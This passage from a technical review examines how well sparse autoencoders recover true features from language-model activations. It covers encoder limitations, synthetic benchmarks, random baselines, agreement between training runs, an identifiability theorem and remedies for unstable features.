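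The first entry of an SAE's code is $w\cdot x+b$ passed through a ReLU, for some fixed $w$ and $b$. The entry should be 1 for the activations $d_1+d_2$ and $d_1+d_3$. If $w\cdot x+b$ equals 1 at both, it also equals 1 at their midpoint, which is $d_1/2$ because $d_2+d_3=-d_1$. The entry should be $1/2$ there, but the ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged. A TopK encoder also fails, because it can only keep the 1 or replace it with 0.

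One extra layer is enough to fix this example. With $d_1=(1,0)$ and the other two atoms at 120 degrees on either side, the correct first entry is

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x_1+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt that SAEs fall short of optimal recovery, and attribute this to the encoder's simplicity. They also cite the finding that encoders with an extra hidden layer recover codes better and give more interpretable features.

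The error may not show up until features combine in new ways. Suppose the training data contain the first and second features together, and the second and third, but never the first and third. An encoder can then recover the first feature exactly with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2/\sqrt3)$. When the first and third features occur together, the same formula gives $z_1-z_3$, or 0 if that is negative. If both have size 1, the encoder returns 0 and misses the first feature. Iterative coding still gets the right answer, since it does not depend on which pairs occurred during training.

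Iterative coding with an L1 penalty shrinks coefficients below their true values. For a single atom of length 1 and a true coefficient of 1, minimising $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=1-\lambda/2$. Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s, and it also occurs in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs aim to reduce it. A JumpReLU encoder sets entries below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

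How much the one-pass encoder loses on real activations depends on how the network arranges its features. Training shaped the toy network's directions so that they could be read in one pass. In a real network, too, a feature is of little use if the next layer cannot read it, so the network's directions may be easier for an SAE to recover than the three atoms above.

### The encoder or the dictionary

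An SAE can fail because its encoder computes poor codes or because its dictionary has the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), again including Klindt, tried to separate the two causes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

One experiment used generated codes with up to $k$ non-zero entries, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Multiplying these codes by a known matrix gave activations with fewer dimensions than the codes. The training data excluded certain combinations of features, and the test data concentrated on those combinations. Each method's score was the average correlation between its codes and the true ones, which is 1 if they match except for order and scale. A classifier was also trained on the codes to predict whether the first feature exceeded 0.5.

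For iterative inference they used FISTA, a standard algorithm that alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and shrinking small code entries to zero. The conditions differed in the dictionary and in the method of inference:

| Condition | Dictionary | Inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True | FISTA | Near-perfect, also on new combinations |
| Classical dictionary learning | Learned with FISTA | FISTA | Good for small problems, poor for large ones |
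| SAE | Learned by the SAE | One pass | Poor |
| Frozen decoder | Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | No meaningful improvement |
| Refined | Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code | No meaningful improvement |

The features were recoverable, since the classifier in the oracle condition was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The paper gives the oracle condition's lowest correlation with the true codes as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. Across many settings, recovery began to succeed when the number of dimensions passed about $2k\ln(N/k)$. The factor of 2 is close to the factor of 1.9 at which Bruckstein and colleagues' simulations succeeded.

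More data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 active at once, and 47 dimensions, the correlation between dictionary learning's codes and the true codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 samples. For problems with up to 500 features, its classifier reached 92% on new combinations of features, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. At 10,000 features, the correlation was only about 0.3. Dictionary learning still did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so the problem lay in the dictionary it had learned rather than in the inference.

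Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary. The frozen-decoder condition shows that a better encoder can't fix a trained SAE whose atoms point in the wrong directions. But the one-pass encoder may still be why the dictionary is wrong, because an SAE learns the two together. If the encoder can't compute the right code for the right dictionary, training may produce a wrong dictionary that suits the encoder better. The results on small problems fit this explanation, since iterative inference during training produced a good dictionary and SAE training did not. In a toy example with three features in two dimensions, even an SAE trained with full supervision failed on the held-out pair. The large problems need another explanation, since classical dictionary learning failed there too.

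The differences were small on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy was 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with no dictionary. The experiment shows that iterative coding is practical with 16,384 atoms, but it doesn't test new combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

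### Tests on data with known features

Simulated activations also allow a direct check of whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them per input. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct number of atoms and average sparsity. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, and Matryoshka SAEs require the first atoms in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

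When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, about five times as many as the others (7–9%), even though all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance.

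Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common ones. In this simulation, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The features TopK recovered therefore account for almost all activations. The low number of recovered features matters most to someone looking for rare ones, such as signs of an unusual but dangerous behaviour.

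This is also a very hard test. By the $2k\ln(N/k)$ rule, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the test provided. Exact codes probably couldn't be recovered even with the true dictionary. But TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, which shows that an SAE can still learn the right directions with this few dimensions, so the difficulty doesn't explain why the other three did poorly.

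Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with more of the structure that real features probably have. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. By the same rule, about 420 dimensions would be enough. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and only one of the features directly below "dog" can be active at a time. They recommend an SAE with only 4,096 atoms because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer atoms than there are features too.

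They matched each atom to the closest true feature and treated it as a detector for that feature. Precision is the share of the atom's activations for which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences for which the atom activates. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information the SAEs missed, in a form that a linear classifier could read.

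Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs, not the assumption that features are linear. The benchmark shows that SAEs fall short when features are linear, but it can't show that features are linear in language models, where the assumption may be false and SAEs may also fall short.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results also show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good feature recovery. An SAE with a matching pursuit encoder reconstructed the activations best of all the types they tested but recovered features poorly. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its feature recovery fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations.

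This seems to contradict the advantage of iterative inference on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' small problems. The results may differ because their dictionaries had an atom for every feature. In the benchmark, three quarters of the features have no atom of their own, and a more flexible encoder has more ways to fit those features' contribution with the wrong atoms.

Rankings of SAE types don't carry over well between tests. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest atom. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 when 20 entries were active, and TopK came first with 0.64. This measure averages over all the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's includes only the features that atoms match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matryoshka SAEs had many inactive atoms at low sparsity levels,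 which might explain part of the disagreement.

### The effect of a wrong sparsity level

In both simulations the number of active features is known, but on real activations the analyst has to guess it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build on their earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which found that an incorrect L0 makes an SAE learn incorrect features. In particular, the SAE can mix features that tend to occur together into a single atom.

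The earlier TopK calculation for two perpendicular features shows how this happens. With $k=1$, the tilt of the best axes depends on $q$, the share of inputs with both features among those with at least one. Two independent features that are each active 5% of the time have $q\approx0.026$, which tilts the axes by only 1.5 degrees. If they occur together often enough that $q=0.3$, the tilt is about 20 degrees, even though each feature is as rare as before. The tilt grows because the SAE must reconstruct more two-feature inputs with one atom, and a mixed atom does this better than a pure one.

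If $k$ is too high, TopK can stop favouring the true axes, as it does in this example at $k=2$. A large $k$ can also let atoms activate when their features are absent. In SynthSAEBench, raising the number of active entries increased recall and lowered precision.

It is unclear whether too few or too many active entries is worse. In Korznikov and colleagues' run of the benchmark, where the true average is 34, all four types of SAE matched the true directions better with 100 active entries than with 20, and TopK improved from 0.64 to 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that about 25 active entries was a good setting for most types by F1, which measures how well an SAE detects features. The best setting may have been below the true number because an SAE with atoms for only a quarter of the features can represent only some of the 34 active ones.

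### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms stay random and training adjusts only the encoder and biases. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random and training adjusts the atoms and thresholds. In the "soft-frozen" decoder version, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If standard measures detect real features, fully trained SAEs should score clearly better on them than all three versions.

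These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and about 160 active per input:

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection, one atom | Concept detection, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

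Concept detection measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the atoms most relevant to a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing code entries can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as its language. On an automated interpretability test, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained version scored 0.90.

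Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons across layers and models. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 of these and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. But the gaps in one-atom concept detection are small enough that a good score there is weak evidence that an SAE learned the right directions.

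The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its atoms can still learn a great deal. An atom can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom could match an arbitrary feature while staying within their limit is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match but not a partial one, so the fully frozen decoder is the cleaner comparison.

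Causal editing looks different in that comparison, and it gives some evidence that training found useful directions, at least at layer 12. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that level, while the trained SAE scored 0.72. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so similar scores for the frozen decoder there don't show that random atoms are good at editing.

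The baselines also can't settle whether TopK's advantage in the simulations extends to language models. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK came close to the trained version too, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that its advantage is an artefact of the simulation. But if these measures can't confirm that an SAE has recovered the true features, similar scores for the frozen and trained versions don't show that TopK failed to recover them.

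### Choices for fitting a dictionary

An analyst can test a planned SAE on simulated activations before using it on real ones. The simulation should have the same number of dimensions as the real layer and include rare, correlated and hierarchical features. Comparing $M$ with $2k\ln(N/k)$ for several guesses of $k$ and $N$ gives a rough idea of whether the codes are recoverable. An SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to do better on a language model, though success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success there. TopK is a reasonable first choice for recovering directions, since it did best in both of Korznikov and colleagues' simulations and on their run of SynthSAEBench.

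It is worth training dictionaries at several sparsity levels. Explained variance is a poor way to choose among them because it usually rises as more entries become active, so comparing the dictionaries is more useful. If an atom's direction shifts steadily as $k$ changes, the atom may be a mixture of features that occur together. A stable direction is better evidence of a single feature, though features that always occur together could also produce a stable mixture.

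Running FISTA on the trained SAE's dictionary for a sample of activations is a way to check the encoder that takes little compute. If the FISTA codes and the encoder's codes often differ in which atoms are active, a zero in the SAE's code is weak evidence that the feature is absent. Replacing the encoder makes sense only if the dictionary is good, and the results for matching pursuit are a reason to test the replacement on simulated data first.

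Any measure offered as evidence of real features needs a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data with the same settings, using several random seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. The fully frozen decoder should be the most important of these baselines.

If the analyst has labelled examples of a concept, a supervised classifier will often detect it better than an SAE. But the classifier can also fail on new combinations of features. In the three-atom example, the linear rule $x_1+x_2/\sqrt3>0.5$ perfectly detects whether the first feature exceeds 0.5 on the training pairs. On the unseen pair, it is right only 62.5% of the time if both values are uniform between 0 and 1. The labelled test data should therefore include combinations absent from the training data.

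## Checking whether separate training runs agree

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, but an analyst can train a second SAE from a new random start and compare it with the first. If the data and the sparsity constraint determine the features, both runs should find the same atoms, only in a different order. Disagreement is evidence against a dictionary, but the two runs could also agree without the dictionary being correct.

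### Matching atoms and codes

Researchers usually train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They then compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one SAE and every atom of another, and use it to pair the atoms. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each atom with its most similar counterpart, even if several atoms share the same one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

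The choice between the two methods seems to matter little, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that they gave nearly identical sets of matched features. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation.

Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Chance would almost never produce such a match, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.14 to a given atom. But the threshold is loose for identifying single features, because an even mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 to each. In the earlier two-feature example, a run that found the true axes and a run that found the axes at 45 degrees would count as agreeing completely. A threshold of 0.9, or about 26 degrees,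 would count them as disagreeing, which is a reason to report the share of matches at several thresholds.

The codes need to be compared separately from the atoms. After matching the atoms, the analyst runs both SAEs on the same new activations and divides the number of atoms active in both codes by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active atoms and they share 20, this overlap is $20/60\approx0.33$. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes this measure. It also reports the L2 distance between the aligned codes, because the overlap ignores the sizes of the entries.

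### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on a feedforward layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

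Most of the missing features did not appear in further runs either. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8\approx0.013$). The chance of reappearing therefore varies widely between features, from those found in almost every run to those found in almost no others.

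Some features found in only one run are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

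*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 position paper by Song and colleagues, is more optimistic. It argues that TopK SAEs learn stable dictionaries, as measured by the average cosine similarity between matched atoms. Part of the disagreement may come from the metric. An average of 0.81 could mean that half the pairs have a similarity of 0.97 and half 0.65, in which case only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match, which an average over atoms does not measure.

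Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a larger $k$, and more overlap after longer training. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello report that stability depends heavily on details such as encoder initialisation. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had only 4,096 atoms and an average similarity of 0.81. These differences could plausibly explain the gap between the two conclusions, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

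### 96 runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 atoms and $k=64$, and only the initial weights differed. They took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its atoms, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

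By this definition, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. Another table in the paper lists 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same layer and dictionary size. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE | Active entries | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
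|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Raising $k$ in TopK improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. The two-feature example suggests why, since TopK stopped favouring any orientation there once $k$ was large enough to keep both entries. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable features, but they explain less variance than TopK at about the same number of active entries. Low explained variance alone does not account for their stability, because TopK with 32 active entries explains about as much variance as the L1 version with 91 but has nine times the share of unstable features.

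L1 is more stable across runs, but it does not necessarily find the right features. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, TopK recovered most of the true features, while ReLU recovered none. An L1 penalty can also lead every run to the same wrong axes, as in the earlier example of two features that always occur together.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

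The results also varied by model and layer, so a stability figure from one model is a poor guide to stability in another. With 16,384 atoms, the unstable share was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 atoms reduced the share to 9% in that GPT-2 layer but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### What the unstable features do

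Unstable features matter less to the reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one. At these average rates, that removes about 1.6 times as many activations, but deleting the unstable features still did far less damage to the explained variance and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

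Stable and unstable features also differ in their explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature was explained as words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one as the phrase "so as to". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 features.

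Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score highly on these SAEs, so comparing runs revealed a failure that the interpretability score would have missed.

### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

Two runs can disagree on individual atoms and still agree on the space the atoms span. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of that space by its effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if the atoms spread evenly over them and is lower if they favour some directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, sets of unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for stable sets of the same size. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured other runs' unstable atoms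 almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

They infer that many runs choose different axes within the same region, as happens when a rotation leaves the fit unchanged. The phrase "reproducible subspace" overstates the evidence. The unstable atoms concentrate in some directions, but the subspace has 450 dimensions, well over half of the full space. A shared subspace could also arise without any shared features. If each run drew its unstable atoms at random from the same elongated cloud of directions, the runs would share the cloud's long axes without sharing any atoms.

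Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the proposed mechanism can produce unstable atoms. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, each activation being the sum of eight features. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions closely, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The atoms that the SAEs learned for the plane still spanned more similar subspaces across runs than expected by chance.

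But rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. At a threshold of 0.7, each atom matches every direction within about 46 degrees of it, so four evenly spaced atoms would match every direction in the plane. A reappearance rate of 25% means that the learned atoms either bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed in some of the generic features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

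### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Even if every run learned the same dictionary, the codes could differ. Take four atoms in a plane:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=(0,1),\qquad d_3=\tfrac1{\sqrt5}(2,1),\qquad d_4=\tfrac1{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The activation $(3,3)$ equals both $3d_1+3d_2$ and $\sqrt5\,d_3+\sqrt5\,d_4$. One run's encoder could use $d_1$ and $d_2$, and another's could use $d_3$ and $d_4$. Both codes have two non-zero entries and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they share no active atoms.

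Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that, for any continuous encoder with $k$-sparse codes, they can construct a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different atoms on some inputs. Because the dictionary is specially constructed, the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem, but it does mean that comparing dictionaries cannot rule the problem out.

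The restricted isometry property would exclude such dictionaries, but checking it for every possible set of atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that covers only combinations that occur in the data. For each pair of inputs, $S$ is the set of atoms active on at least one of them. The dictionary may change the squared length of any code that uses only atoms in $S$ by at most a fraction $\delta$.

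To measure how well a dictionary meets this condition, they use a quantity that, for atoms of length 1, equals

$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j\in S}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2 .$$

$\mathcal R$ is zero if the atoms in $S$ are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it averages $79/768\approx0.10$. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a value of 0.183, so the atoms in these sets overlap more than random ones would. Adding $\mathcal R$ to the training loss as a penalty reduced it to 0.114 in an otherwise similar SAE. But $\mathcal R$ is an average, so a low value doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$, which depends on the worst code. To save computation, $\mathcal R$ was also estimated from the $2k$ atoms with the largest encoder readings on a single input instead of from pairs of inputs.

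### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy the approximate property and three further conditions. First, features must occur in varied enough combinations that, for every atom, some pair of active sets shares only that atom, and no two atoms always occur together. Second, the codes within each active set must vary in all $k$ directions. Third, the reconstruction error must be very small on every input.

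The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's intersection argument. Each active set spans a subspace, and a small reconstruction error forces that subspace to lie close to one in the other SAE. The approximate property keeps different subspaces apart, so their intersections lead to matching atoms. As the reconstruction error shrinks to zero, so do the remaining differences in the atoms and codes.

After the paper was accepted, its authors translated the argument into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Doing so showed that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak, so they replaced it with a stronger one. Lean now verifies the main argument, but not the step that derives a varied enough batch of codes from the new assumption.

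The bound on the error shows how far trained SAEs are from meeting the theorem's conditions. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error on any input, the theorem requires

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. In the best case, $\delta=0$, and for activations of length 1, $\zeta$ cannot be much above 1. With $k=40$, the error must then stay below about 0.7% of the activation's length. The best of the SAEs on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, so its typical error was about 38% of the length. The theorem therefore identifies what can make runs disagree, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these trained SAEs is reproducible.

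It also guarantees only that two SAEs agree with each other, not that they match the true features. The same argument would guarantee a match with the true dictionary if that dictionary had the same number of atoms and met the same conditions, but nobody can check this on real activations.

### Simulated gains and mixed results on real activations

To bring SAEs closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues make three changes to TopK. The code keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so entries can be negative and one atom can serve for a direction and its opposite. The training loss includes the penalty on $\mathcal R$. Finally, the encoder refines its code in five steps:

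$$z^{(i)}=\text{AbsTopK}_k\big(Az^{(i-1)}+W(x-b)\big),\qquad z^{(0)}=0,$$

where AbsTopK is the new selection rule and $A$ is a learned matrix that lets the current code influence the next one.

They tested the changes cumulatively on simulated activations, Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. All three datasets had 768 dimensions, and the SAEs used 4,096 atoms and $k=40$. The table gives the overlap between the active atoms of two runs, with the average similarity of their matched atoms in brackets.

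| SAE | Simulated | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 (0.606) | 0.398 (0.813) | 0.519 (0.836) |
| With signed entries | 0.487 (0.935) | 0.631 (0.873) | 0.524 (0.862) |
| And with the penalty | 0.487 (0.933) | 0.526 (0.858) | 0.585 (0.846) |
| And with the five-step encoder | 0.997 (0.999) | 0.375 (0.797) | 0.356 (0.807) |

On the simulated data, the three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11, where two codes share about eight of their 40 active atoms, to 0.997, where they share almost all of them. Part of this gain comes from how the simulation generates data. Its true codes contain as many negative entries as positive ones, but a standard TopK code cannot have negative entries, so it would need 8,192 atoms to represent the 4,096 features in both directions. The baseline therefore could not have found the right codes.

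The rest of the gain came from the five-step encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit. With signed entries and a one-pass encoder, the runs' dictionaries already agreed well, but the overlap between their codes was 0.487. It rose to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues switched to orthogonal matching pursuit, so the one-pass encoder was the main obstacle to agreement between the codes.

On real activations, the same encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest agreement. Two runs on Pythia-160M shared about 22 of 40 active atoms with all three changes, compared with 23 for plain TopK and 31 with signed entries alone. The penalty increased agreement on DINOv2 but reduced it on Pythia-160M. On both models, codes from matching pursuit agreed less across runs than codes from the SAEs' own encoders.

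Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and they also mention that the SAEs may be too small for the data. The second possibility fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, where SAEs had too few atoms and a more flexible encoder also improved reconstruction but not feature recovery. The near-perfect result on simulated data came from a simulation that gave every feature an atom, so it is weak evidence about language models if they have more features than an SAE has atoms.

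### The amount of training data

Features also need more training data to stabilize than reconstruction does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026; not the Ghosh group that studied rotation-invariant learners) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature.

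For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Even the smallest runs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction after a short training run is therefore weak evidence that the individual features have settled.

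Unlike a comparison of seeds, this experiment has no second run on 500 million activations, so we don't know how closely two fully trained SAEs would agree. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. A shared start would probably make the runs agree more than independent starts would.

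The amount of training is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, but these cannot both be true with their fixed batch size. If they used each activation once, the smaller runs also made fewer updates, and shorter training may explain some of the effect.

### Remedies for instability

Most remedies restrict the dictionary further. Archetypal SAEs build their atoms from averages of real activations, so an atom cannot point in a direction far from the data. Fel and colleagues found that this improved stability in vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations, they could not reach competitive reconstruction.

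Ordered SAEs, which Wang, Quach and colleagues proposed, put the atoms in a fixed order and train successively larger groups, each starting from the first atom, to reconstruct the activation. This removes the freedom to reorder atoms. Matching atoms between runs already allows for reordering, so any real gain in agreement has to come from training the early atoms to explain as much as possible. That training can single out one set of directions, though not necessarily the true ones.

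A penalty on the SAE's weights gives a larger apparent improvement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty to TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. Among features that had not collapsed during training, the share found in separate runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features collapsed. In one penalised SAE with $k=40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, and 35% of these is about 600. Two percent of the original dictionary is about 330, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did.

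Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size. Their unpenalised SAEs also agreed far less across training runs than those of Paulo and Belrose, so the penalty may help less when the training recipe is already more stable.

Pooling features from several runs avoids changing the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the dictionaries of separate SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these atoms explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its average score on an automated interpretability test rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores on two tests of targeted edits fell slightly. The further training made some atoms less reproducible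 again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Pooling suits an analyst who can train several SAEs and wants a dictionary that other people can reproduce. The stability of a pooled dictionary is weaker evidence that its features are real, because pooling selects features for stability. The same applies to methods that train several SAEs together and reward them for learning similar features. To test such a dictionary, the analyst needs evidence that wasn't used to choose it, such as whether changing a code entry has the predicted effect on the network.

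## When the sparsest dictionary is not the true one

An optimiser can find the sparsest dictionary on every run without finding the true features. A sparsity constraint favours short codes, and the true features don't always give the shortest ones. The clearest case is when one feature implies another.

### Animals and dogs

Let $a$ and $d$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "animal" and "dog", each of size 1 when present. Every dog input is also an animal input, so its activation is $a+d$. With the true dictionary, its code is $(1,1)$, which has an L1 norm of 2. If we replace $d$ with the normalised sum $m=(a+d)/\sqrt2$, the same activation equals $\sqrt2\,m$, so its code becomes $(0,\sqrt2)$ and the L1 norm falls to about 1.41. An input with some other animal has the activation $a$, whose code has an L1 norm of 1 with either dictionary.

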